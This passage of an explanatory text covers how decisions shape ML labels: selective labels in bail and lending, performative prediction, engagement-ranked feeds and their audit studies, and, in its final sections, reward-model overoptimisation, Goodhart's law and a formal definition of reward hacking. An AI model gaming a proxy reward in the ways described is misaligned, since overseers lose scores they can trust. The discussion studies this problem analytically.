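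Tal distinguishes this bias from the use of a proxy. A hospital that uses healthcare cost as a proxy for illness can look for a better label, because cost and illness are different kinds of quantity. Actual death and death under equal care are the same kind of quantity, but nobody can record the second for patients who received unequal care. More records from the same hospital would not reveal the bias either, because the doctors' habits stay the same.

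Tal compares the problem to timekeeping. The official definition of the second refers to a caesium atom free from outside disturbance, which no laboratory can provide. Physicists therefore estimate how far each atomic clock departs from the ideal and include the uncertainty of that estimate in the clock's stated accuracy. Tal wants the stated accuracy of medical models to include this kind of uncertainty too. This is harder in a hospital because no theory of doctors' behaviour is as precise as the physics of caesium.

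Supervised learning can be defended as a way to predict the world as it is, and for some users that is enough. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the pneumonia model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments. An insurer wants to know how many customers will die under the care they normally get. The prediction is accurate because patients get that care, so a doctor who uses it to change the care can no longer rely on it.

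Equal care is also an incomplete specification until the doctor decides which care to hold equal. Suppose a third group of patients would die 60% of the time at home and 58% in intensive care. They face the highest risk under either care, but an intensive care bed would save 2 in 100 of them, compared with 15 in 100 asthma patients. To allocate beds, a doctor needs the difference between each group's risk at home and its risk in intensive care. Tal allows for this by noting that physicians may want to compare predictions under several treatments.

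### When a decision hides the outcome

A bank must lend to people to find out whether they repay, and a court must release defendants to find out whether they commit new crimes while awaiting trial. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, because an earlier decision determines which examples have a label.

Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications, grants 6,000 loans and sees 300 defaults. The default rate among its borrowers is 5%. If it had lent to everyone, the rate could have been anything from 3% (if all the rejected applicants had repaid) to 43% (if none had). The bank cannot narrow this range from its records without further assumptions.

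The usual assumption is that rejected applicants would have behaved like accepted ones with the same recorded features. This fails if loan officers use information that is missing from the records. For example, officers may have accepted applicants with low credit scores only if they had just found a steady job. If 8% of these borrowers default, a model trained on them will predict an 8% default rate for everyone with a low score, though the rejected applicants might have defaulted 25% of the time.

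A standard correction for missing labels gives more weight to examples from groups that rarely have them. If judges release one in ten defendants of some kind, each released defendant counts ten times. This fails if judges never release such defendants, because there are no labelled examples to weight. De Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the records contain everything relevant. They propose using the cases on which experts consistently agree as extra training data. This helps if the experts are right, but the model also learns any prejudice they share.

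Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with the missing outcomes differently in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of more than 750,000 bail cases in New York City. They trained a model to predict whether a released defendant would fail to appear in court, the risk that judges are told to consider under New York law. Their method, called *contraction*, relies on some judges being more lenient than others and on defendants being assigned to them more or less by chance.

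Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a stricter judge releases 80 of 100. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 90 and have the model pick the 10 riskiest to jail. They know what the remaining 80 did because the lenient judge released them. If fewer people missed court in this group than among the 80 the stricter judge released, the model chose better than the stricter judge did. The comparison requires no guesses about missing outcomes, but it can only test jailing more of the people the lenient judge released, not releasing anyone that judge detained.

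The study's best-known figures come from a broader simulation, in which the model decided whom to release from the whole pool. Failures to appear fell by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the courts could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in failures to appear. Unlike contraction, this simulation required the researchers to fill in outcomes for people whom judges had jailed, using released defendants with the same recorded features. The figures are therefore too optimistic if judges saw warning signs that the records omit. Contraction supports the finding that judges often misjudge risk, but it does not confirm the exact percentages.

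### When the prediction changes the outcome

When people act on a prediction, their actions can change the outcome. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a forecast that a disease will spread, which prompts public health measures and then looks wrong because the measures worked.

Perdomo and colleagues gave the problem its standard mathematical form in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Ordinary supervised learning assumes that examples come from a fixed source. In *performative prediction*, the source depends on the model in use. If θ stands for the model's parameters, D(θ) is the distribution of examples that people would see after putting that model into use. The *performative risk* of a model is its expected loss on the examples that it brings about itself:

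performative risk of θ = expected loss of θ on D(θ)

A model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower expected loss on D(θ), so retraining on the data that follow its use would return the same model. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on the data that follow its own use. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) points out that optimality is counterfactual, because it concerns data that other models would have produced.

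Suppose a bank charges more interest to borrowers with a higher predicted risk, and the higher payments push some of them into default. In one group of similar borrowers, 10% would default with no surcharge, and each point of predicted risk adds half a point:

actual default rate = 10% + 0.5 × predicted rate

The bank trains its first model on loans from before the surcharge, then retrains every year on the latest results.

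| Year | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 15% |
| 2 | 15% | 17.5% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 18.75% |
| 4 | 18.75% | 19.4% |
| Eventually | 20% | 20% |

The prediction of 20% is stable and looks perfectly calibrated, and the bank's data contains no sign that the surcharge caused half of the defaults.

The stable point is not optimal, however. With a prediction p and an actual rate q, the average squared error is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is 0.16 at the stable point. A model that predicted 0% would lead to no surcharge and a default rate of 10%, so its error would be 0.10. This model would have the lowest performative risk even though it would be wrong about every borrower who defaulted.

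Retraining converges here because each change in the prediction moves the outcome by only half as much. If the outcome moved more than the prediction, each round would take the model further from the stable point. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) reports that Perdomo and colleagues proved general conditions under which retraining reaches a stable model with close to the lowest possible loss.

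Stronger effects can make a stable model very bad, even when retraining reaches it. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk. The same happens in the bank example if each point of predicted risk adds 0.8 points to the default rate. Retraining then leads to a prediction of 50%, which has an error of 0.25, the highest of any prediction. Predictions of 0% and 100% are both optimal, with an error of 0.10, but 10% of borrowers default in the first case and 90% in the second. Performative optimality measures how well a model predicts, so a model can score well by making bad outcomes more certain.

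The pneumonia model would produce a different kind of loop, in which its predictions for asthma patients alternate between low and high risk. Zezulka and Genin, in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (2025), call the low-risk prediction a potential self-defeating prophecy. If doctors sent those patients home because of it, more of them would die and the prediction would be wrong. If the hospital then retrained the model on these outcomes, it would predict high risk, and doctors would return asthma patients to intensive care. More of them would survive, and the next retrained model would predict low risk again.

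Zezulka and Genin consider self-fulfilling predictions of high risk more insidious, because nothing appears to go wrong. They discuss employment offices that predict who will stay unemployed. In Swiss records, high-risk workers had been less likely to get places on the most effective training programmes, although they stood to benefit most. An office that treated them as hopeless would deny them places, and their continued unemployment would seem to confirm the prediction. Zezulka and Genin recommend predicting how each worker would do under each programme. Officials could then use the same predictions whether they wanted to help the worst-off first or reduce unemployment as cheaply as possible.

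### The case against predicting individuals' futures

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) include these problems in a broader argument against using machine learning to predict people's futures and then making decisions about them based on those predictions. They call this practice *predictive optimization*. Their examples include scores for bail, child welfare investigations, hiring and loans. Developers promise that such systems are accurate, fair and efficient.

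The critics raise seven objections:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A student may be likely to drop out because of a planned move to another city, and extra teaching would not change that.
- The label is often a poor proxy for what people care about.
- The training data differ from the people whom the system will judge. Lenders, for instance, have repayment data only on past borrowers.
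- Many events in people's lives are hard to predict by any method.
- When groups differ in how often the outcome occurs, some differences in error rates between them are unavoidable.
- People cannot effectively contest a decision that nobody can explain to them.
- People change their behaviour to suit the system. A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have given patients a reason to neglect their own.

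None of these objections alone would rule out every system. But Wang and colleagues argue that a developer cannot repair a system's accuracy and fairness and still deliver the promised efficiency, because the remedies use up the savings that made prediction attractive. Measuring the effect of a decision takes experiments, which can last years if the outcome is loan repayment, and a proper appeals process takes staff. They conclude that developers should have to justify a system before using it, instead of leaving others to prove harm afterwards.

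"Against Predictive Optimization" draws on a search of 387 articles, reports and web pages, which turned up 47 possible examples, and examines eight of the most consequential. It reports concrete or partial evidence for every one of its objections in all eight. This is good evidence that the flaws are common, but it does not show that people would fare better without the systems, because the study did not compare outcomes with and without them. The 2023 draft called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate", while the abstract of the 2024 journal version says that the concerns cause it to "fail on its own terms", which is a claim that it does not do what its developers promise.

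Defenders answer that the alternatives are also poor. In a working paper on criminal justice, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who also worked on the bail study, and a co-author write that different judges treat similar defendants very differently, and that the same judge varies from day to day. Johnson and Zhang make a similar case against the fixed categories that welfare offices use, which are crude and seldom tested. Wang and colleagues reply that offices could test their rules, and that simple formulas often predict about as well as machine learning. A formula that can be worked out by hand would be easier to contest, but if it were fitted to the same records, it would still be based on the same altered outcomes.

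Kleinberg and others offered another defence in 2015, arguing that some decisions need only a prediction. Carrying an umbrella does not affect the rain, so a good forecast is enough. Wang and colleagues say they have found no real policy problem of this kind. Bail comes closer than they allow, since a defendant in jail can hardly fail to appear in court, so detention's immediate effect on that outcome is known. But detention's effect on the defendant's job or later offending is not known, and a judge who sets a bail amount, rather than choosing between jail and release, may change the risk being predicted.

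Sometimes an agency does not need to predict individuals' futures, for example if it gives aid to every pupil in the poorest schools instead of scoring each pupil. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) cites a mathematical model by Shirali and colleagues in which selecting individuals works better than selecting whole units, such as schools, only if inequality between the units is low and the budget is high.

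### What trials and assumptions can recover

The two sides have moved closer together. All four critics and Perdomo co-wrote the 35-author working paper *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025). Without rejecting prediction, the paper proposes treating the introduction of a model as a change of policy and studying the whole chain from prediction to decision to outcome. Accuracy on old data is then only one part of the evaluation.

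Making a decision at random is the most direct way to learn its effect. A bank could lend to 200 randomly chosen applicants whom it would normally reject. If 60 of them defaulted, the bank would estimate a default rate of 30% for the rejected group, with a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. It would also lose money on those loans. In medicine, a random decision can kill a patient, and Caruana and colleagues note that randomising care to collect better data is usually unethical.

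Without a trial, researchers can sometimes estimate the same quantity from ordinary records. The death rate that patients with features x would have under treatment t equals the observed rate among those who received t, if two assumptions hold. First, among patients with the same recorded features, the choice of treatment must not depend on anything else that affects survival. Second, some patients with each combination of features must have received each treatment.

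If all 1,000 asthma patients went to intensive care, the second assumption fails, and no statistical method can recover their risk at home from those records alone. If 50 stayed home and 10 of them died, the estimated risk is 20%, with a standard error of 5.7 percentage points. But doctors may have kept only the mildest cases out of intensive care. If 8% of those patients died, the records would show about 4 deaths, and home treatment would look much safer than it is for asthma patients in general. Researchers cannot rule this out from the data, so they have to ask the doctors how they chose which patients to send to intensive care.

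Randomising access to the model is often easier than randomising treatment. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year trial of data-driven advising for students, in which graduation rates at Georgia State University rose by 7 percentage points. Such a trial measures the combined effect of the predictions and the advisers' work, so it does not show how much the predictions contributed. In another experiment, caseworkers received a tool that recommended the programme with the best estimated effect for each jobseeker, but they largely ignored it. Even an accurate tool can fail to change outcomes if people don't use it, and a test on old records would not reveal this.

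From a trial or a causal assumption, we can learn average outcomes for groups of similar people, but not what would have happened to a particular patient under the treatment not given. A small trial can also miss effects that appear only when everyone uses a model. Applicants have little reason to change their behaviour if one bank tests a new credit score on a few hundred of them, but they may well do so once every bank relies on it.

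## When clicks are the label

A news site learns within seconds whether someone clicked on a headline. The click is a convenient label because it costs nothing and people cannot disagree about it as they do about whether a comment is toxic. A site that shows 20 headlines a day to each of a million visitors collects 20 million labelled examples daily, about seventeen times as many as AlexNet was trained on. But a click is a proxy for what the reader gets out of an article, and it depends partly on what the site chose to show.

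Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that most large platforms rank the posts, videos or articles in each user's feed primarily by predicted *engagement*. Engagement means recorded behaviour such as clicks, replies, shares and viewing time. Their paper grew out of a workshop with 18 people, many of them from the platforms, so some of its findings rest on company results that outsiders cannot check.

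### From a log of clicks to a ranked feed

Suppose the news site wants to order its front page separately for each reader. It starts with a log with one row for each time it showed an article to someone. Each row contains the inputs, such as the article's topic and what the reader clicked on before, and the label, which is 1 if the reader clicked and 0 if not. The rows labelled 0 are essential because a model trained only on clicks would learn to predict a click every time.

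The engineers train a model on these rows with the same cross-entropy loss as the cat classifier. When a reader opens the site, the program takes a few hundred recent articles, calculates the probability that this reader will click on each one, and shows them from highest probability to lowest. The reader's response adds new rows to the log, and the engineers regularly retrain the model on them.

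Social networks usually predict several actions and add them up:

score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(like) + w₃ × P(reply) + …

The ranking code that X (formerly Twitter) has published predicts the probability of 15 user actions, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Some, such as blocking or reporting an author, are signs that the user dislikes a post. The probabilities come from data, but somebody has to decide how much weight each one gets. Companies would like to know which weights keep the most users coming back in the long run. Cunningham and colleagues write that finding out takes many large, long experiments, and that the industry has no agreed method.

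### Why the top article gets the clicks

People click more on items near the top of a page, whatever their merit. This is called *position bias*. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025), in *Ranking for Engagement*, cite several studies of it and build it into a mathematical model of a social network. A simple way to describe the effect is to split a click into two steps:

P(click) = P(reader looks at the item) × P(reader clicks after looking)

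Suppose that 90% of readers look at the first headline and 30% look at the tenth. A good article is in tenth place, and 10% of the readers who look at it click, which is 3% of all readers. A weaker article is in first place, and only 4% of the readers who look at it click, but that is 3.6% of all readers. In the log, the weaker article looks more attractive. A model trained on that log would leave it at the top, where it would collect still more clicks.

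Engineers can correct for this if they know what fraction of readers look at each position. Dividing each article's click rate by that fraction gives 10% for the good article (3% / 0.3) and 4% for the weaker one (3.6% / 0.9). To estimate how much each position matters, the site can show a small random group of visitors the articles in random order. Those visitors get a worse page, but any difference in their click rates between positions must come from the positions themselves. An article that the site never shows has no label to correct, like a loan applicant whom the bank rejected.

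### The argument for ranking by engagement

Even a perfect correction for position yields only an accurate prediction of clicks. The case for ranking by that prediction goes as follows:

1. People choose what benefits them.
2. Clicks reveal what people choose.
3. So a ranking by predicted clicks is a ranking by benefit.

Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour *revealed preferences*, and those people report when asked *stated preferences*. Economists have often trusted behaviour more, because survey answers may not predict what people do, and people may give the answer they think a researcher wants.

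Experiments at the platforms also seem to support the argument. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Facebook and Instagram moved some users to a mostly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over the next three months. Twitter users in a long-running chronological test group saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. The ranked feeds in these tests also used quality scores and other rules, so predicted engagement may not account for the whole difference. Critics of engagement ranking still have to explain why people used the ranked feeds more.

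Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested the first premise in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They trained models to predict how much a person would "actually" want to read a news article and how much that person would "ideally" want to. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 posts and then received a recommendation chosen from ten other articles. The researchers compared the two kinds of recommendation among the 2,504 people for whom the two differed.

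| | Article people actually want | Article people ideally want |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (1 to 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off afterwards (1 to 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (1 to 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |

Everyone had to read the recommended article before rating it, so the ratings do not come only from people who liked the headline. Whether the premise holds depends on what "benefit" means. People preferred the articles they enjoyed more, but not the ones they thought left them better off. They were also willing to pay about a fifth more for the service that recommended what they ideally wanted. Each participant read only one article, and some may have said that personal finance tips did them more good than a celebrity paternity scandal because that answer sounded better.

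The second premise is weaker for clicks than for most purchases, since a click shows only that the headline was more tempting than the others on the screen. Other kinds of engagement are ambiguous too. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a "like" on a picture of a celebrity at an awards ceremony could be for the ceremony, the artist or the dress. A reply may be angry. They also quote Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, who wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content close to the limit of what the site allows "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

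The conclusion can also fail when both premises are roughly true. Suppose 10% of the people who see item A click on it and 20% of those who click are satisfied, while 6% of the people who see item B click on it and 80% of those who click are satisfied.

| Per 100 people who see the item | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 10 | 6 |
| Satisfied readers | 2 | 4.8 |
| Disappointed readers | 8 | 1.2 |

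A perfectly accurate click model predicts click probabilities of 0.10 for A and 0.06 for B, so it ranks A first, although B satisfies more than twice as many readers. Clicks overstate satisfaction by so much more for A than for B that the order reverses. A would have to satisfy 48% of the readers who click on it to match B.

Researchers cannot easily establish how often real feeds contain items like A. Many workshop participants had found that posts with higher predicted engagement tended to have lower quality scores, especially in politics and health. But this pattern can appear in data from a feed that already ranks by both engagement and quality, even if the two are unrelated among all posts, because a low-quality post gets into that feed only if its predicted engagement is high. Researchers have therefore turned to comparing whole feeds.

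### Twitter users rate their own feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the tweets Twitter's algorithm chose for people with those they would otherwise have seen. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter had selected for each of them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all these tweets in random order, without first seeing them in the feed.

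The researchers measured differences in standard deviations (SD). Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 SD small and 0.5 SD medium. Tweets in the engagement-ranked feed expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the author's political opponents (0.24 SD) than those in the chronological feed. After reading the engagement-ranked tweets, people felt worse about the opposing side (−0.17 SD).

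For each tweet, survey respondents also said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. They slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, by 0.06 SD, but preferred the chronological selection for political tweets, by 0.18 SD. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time with the engagement-ranked feed, so for political tweets their stated preference conflicts with their behaviour.

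The audit captured only ten tweets per feed at one moment, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. It also measured the combined effect of everything Twitter's software did at the time, not of predicting engagement alone. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed data from 376 of the participants, with equal numbers leaning left and right. The account of Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of them and in the engagement-ranked feeds of 179. The data do not show whether predicted engagement or some other rule put it there. But accounts that posted more agitating content also gained visibility, which fits the original finding.

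### Three feeds on Bluesky

Researchers who build the ranking algorithm themselves avoid this uncertainty. William Brady and colleagues did so on Bluesky, a social network that allows custom feeds, and published the results in *Nature* in May 2026. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, they randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, another showed the newest posts first, and the third reduced the influence of the most extreme users.

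Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and by nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports a 57.3% rise in political posts after the election, so the nearly 80% figure may apply only to moral outrage. Nearly a quarter of all Bluesky posts contained political language. If the chronological feed had the same share, a 57.3% rise would mean that almost two in five posts in the engagement feed were political.

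People with the engagement feed also came to believe that their network was more hostile to the other party, but the feed did not significantly change how much they posted, liked or shared. This is some evidence against the idea that such feeds quickly make their users more outraged. However, hardly anyone in the trial engaged with toxic or highly emotional posts in the first place, so a change in that behaviour would have been difficult to detect.

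A small, very active group supplies most of the clicks and replies that the algorithm uses to rank posts for everybody else, which may be why engagement is misleading.

After the election, people with the third feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed, so a calmer feed does not necessarily drive users away. Northwestern University writes that the third feed lowered the chance of toxic posts appearing, but Kellogg Insight writes that it only showed fewer posts from accounts that other algorithms over-amplify. If it did target toxic posts, it is no surprise that users saw fewer of them. Bluesky's users also lean left, and the trial lasted only two months.

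### Likes, replies and values on X

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked whether X's feed matches what its users care about. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American users of X, chosen to match the population in ethnicity, gender and party. Participants rated how much 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, mattered to them. The researchers then used a language model to label the values expressed in the posts available to each person, and calculated which values made X more likely to promote a post from a followed account.

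They compared rankings of values using a correlation that is 1 if two rankings are the same and −1 if one reverses the other. The correlation was 0.30 between people's own values and those in the posts of accounts they followed, but −0.15 between people's own values and those that X promoted. The mismatch was greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

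Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. The posts that people liked or reposted matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For posts they replied to, the correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. Only 6.8% of engagements were replies, but code that Twitter released in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

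Suppose a feed gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 27. A pleasant post with a 20% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply scores 0.20 + 0.027 = 0.227. A provocative post with a 5% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.05 + 0.27 = 0.32, so it ranks higher. If the user replies angrily, training on that reply raises the model's predicted chance of a reply to similar posts, and the feed shows more of them.

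The study does not establish this loop. It was observational, and the analysis of people's own behaviour used 961 engagements by 149 people. If 6.8% of those were replies, the central evidence is about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues write that future work must test the mechanism causally. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* overstates the findings when it says that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, since likes and reposts showed the opposite.

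### Does the feed change its users?

If a feed changes what people click on, next month's labels partly reflect this month's ranking, which is an example of performative prediction. The evidence on whether feeds change people's opinions and behaviour is mixed.

In the model by Germano and colleagues, each click adds 1 to an item's popularity, and each like or share adds a further amount η (eta), which the platform chooses. Popular items rank higher, and higher-ranked items get more clicks. People with extreme views are more likely to like or share items that agree with them. Raising η therefore increases engagement but moves extreme items up the ranking, where moderate users click on them too. The items that people read become more polarised and, on average, less accurate.

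Facebook made a change of this kind in 2018, when it gave more weight to shares and reactions. Using surveys from Italy and the United States, Germano and colleagues found that after the change, people who got their political news online moved towards more extreme positions, compared with those who did not get it online. This comparison assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without Facebook's change, which is uncertain in a period with so much political news.

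Randomised trials have found smaller or different effects. The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram detected no change in how people felt about the opposing party after three months. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made political opinions more conservative, but did not make people more hostile to the other side. It also changed which accounts people followed. Earlier recommendations therefore help determine what a chronological feed contains, so it is not a neutral baseline.

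Feeds may also influence what people think is normal to post. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* describes four studies with 7,295 participants in a simulated social network. Engagement ranking made moral and emotional political posts more common in the feed. Participants overestimated how usual such posts were, which was linked to a greater intention to write them. Intentions in a simulation are weaker evidence than the unchanged behaviour of real Bluesky users, but that trial lasted two months and could have missed a slow change.

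Trials that change the feeds of a few thousand people also leave the incentives of people who write posts unchanged. In 2019 a Facebook analysis found that administrators based mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages for groups such as Christians and African Americans. According to Cunningham and colleagues, their main tactic was to copy posts that already had high engagement. Those pages would have existed whether or not a particular user had a chronological feed.

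### What platforms tried instead

Showing the newest posts first is the most obvious alternative to predicting engagement, but in the 2020 experiments it increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The ranked feeds had included quality scores that pushed such posts down, and the chronological feeds used neither these scores nor predicted clicks.

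YouTube kept the predictions but changed the label. In 2012 it moved from maximising clicks to a combination of clicks and viewing time, which a misleading title cannot earn so easily. Viewing time is still a proxy, since somebody may sit through a ten-minute video to find one sentence of useful advice. Other changes concerned quality scores, which depend on the item and not on the viewer. Cunningham and colleagues report how the results developed:

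| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube adds viewing time to clicks | Fewer clicks | More users keep coming back |
| YouTube ranks "trashy" videos lower | Viewing time down 0.5% after three weeks | Viewing time recovers within three months, then exceeds that of a comparison group |
| Facebook removes some quality scores for a test group | About 0.4% more posts viewed after a month | Less activity after two years |

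Platforms typically decide whether to launch a change after an experiment of one or two weeks. Early engagement alone would have made both of YouTube's improvements look like failures and Facebook's removal of quality scores look like a success. Clicks are convenient because they arrive quickly, but that is also part of the problem, because they arrive before a change's longer-term effects appear.

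Companies have also changed the weights on different reactions. Three years after raising the weight of shares and reactions, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. X later changed how it weighted replies, according to its former head of product, Nikita Bier, whose comments appear in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Bier wrote that the company knew angry replies were causing people to see more infuriating posts, so it multiplied the weight of a predicted reply by 15 if the post came from a friend. Bier credits this change with cutting infuriating posts by an order of magnitude, but gave no data. The explanation still supports the mechanism that Epstein and colleagues propose.

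### Asking people what they want to see

Using people's survey answers as labels addresses the problem more directly. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed ranked this way by taking the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated and keeping the ten that person most wanted to see. This selection was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement-ranked feed.

Nearly all of the drop in partisanship and hostility, however, came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. A feed built on stated preferences could therefore show people more of what they already believe. Milli and colleagues found that they could largely avoid this by choosing the less hostile tweet whenever a person had rated two equally. The simulation may also have lacked civil tweets from the other side that people would have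 welcomed, because it had only twenty tweets to choose from and Twitter had selected half of them for engagement.

Few people answer surveys, so companies train a model to predict how everyone else would answer. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual items, though the Knight-Georgetown Institute says they are far from pervasive across the industry. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation. Click models have far more data, so a company that combines the two will be tempted to give most of the weight to clicks.

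In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta asked users in 18 countries how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. This question also suits the company. It appeared at random after both watched and skipped videos, so the 63,708 answers did not come only from people who had already engaged. The answers were better than clicks, likes or other survey questions at predicting whether someone came back the next day. In a 14-day experiment, adding predicted answers to the ranking increased engagement, return visits and content quality.

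Two weeks is a short time, given how YouTube's and Facebook's results reversed. People were also asked whether they would return, not whether they were glad to have come. Their answers correlated at 0.63 with answers to "Was this video worth your time?", a considerable overlap, but a person can expect to return to something they consider a waste of time.

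## When a model is optimised against a learned or automatic score

A language model writes its own text, so training can move it towards any text that gets a high score, whereas a news site that ranks articles by predicted clicks can only choose among the articles its journalists have written. The score may come from a *reward model*, which is trained on human judgments to score outputs, or from an automatic check, such as a test of computer code. Both are proxies for what people want, and training a model to maximise a proxy causes problems that predicting the proxy does not.

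### The best of a thousand drafts

Suppose a company has 1,000 draft answers to a question, whose true values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The company sees only a score, which equals the true value plus an independent error with the same mean and standard deviation. The error is zero on average for a draft picked at random, but it tends to be positive for the draft with the highest score, because a positive error makes a draft more likely to rank first.

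The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard bell curve averages 3.24. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, so the winner's expected score is 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.58. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of such a score is real:

expected true value = average value + (score − average score) × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))

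When the spreads are equal, the fraction is one half, so the winner's expected true value is 2.29. The best draft has a true value of 3.24, but the company usually does not pick it.

| Drafts | Winner's score | Winner's true value | True value of the best draft | Winner's true value if 1 draft in 100 has a huge error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
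| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 0.0 |

With bell-curve errors, a wider search still finds better drafts, although the score increasingly exaggerates how good they are. The last column shows what happens when large errors are common. It assumes that one draft in a hundred, whatever its quality, triggers a fault that adds an enormous random amount to its score. Ten drafts have only about a 10% chance of including one that triggers the fault, but a thousand almost always include one, and then the top-scoring draft is no better than one picked at random. If mainly gibberish triggered the fault, the top-scoring draft would be worse than a random pick.

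El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimising the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends critically on how often the measure and the goal differ by a large amount.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. *Goodhart's law* now usually means that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target, as has happened with some benchmark scores. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which this happens:

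- **Regressional.** Selecting for a high measure also selects for error, as with the thousand drafts. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will probably play less well than their height suggests.
- **Extremal.** Extreme values of the measure occur under conditions in which its usual relationship with the goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its highest readings are a poor guide to damage.
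- **Causal.** Someone changes the measure in a way that does not affect the goal. A teacher who raises the grades in the register has not taught the students anything.
- **Adversarial.** People with other aims respond to the measure. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) recalls that the French colonial government in Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

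The forms often occur together, but they call for different responses. *Embedded Agency* describes the regressional form as the easiest to deal with, because Bayes's rule shows how far to discount a high score, as in the formula above. But halving every score does not change which draft ranks first, so the discount only keeps the company from expecting too much of the winning draft. To pick better drafts, the company needs a score with smaller errors. The extremal form is harder to anticipate, since the measure may work well until the search reaches the region where it fails.

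### When a proxy cannot be exploited

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to optimise a proxy at all. They work with reinforcement learning, in which a *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Let J₁(π) be the total reward that a policy π earns on average under the true reward function, and J₂(π) the same under the proxy. The two reward functions are *hackable* if some pair of policies π and π′ satisfies

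J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

The proxy then prefers the policy that is truly worse. If no such pair exists, the two functions are unhackable.

The theorem applies to environments with finitely many situations and actions, where the reward depends only on the current situation and action. It also requires that the set of possible policies contains an open set, roughly a policy together with all the policies whose probabilities differ very slightly from its own. Under these conditions, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all possible policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

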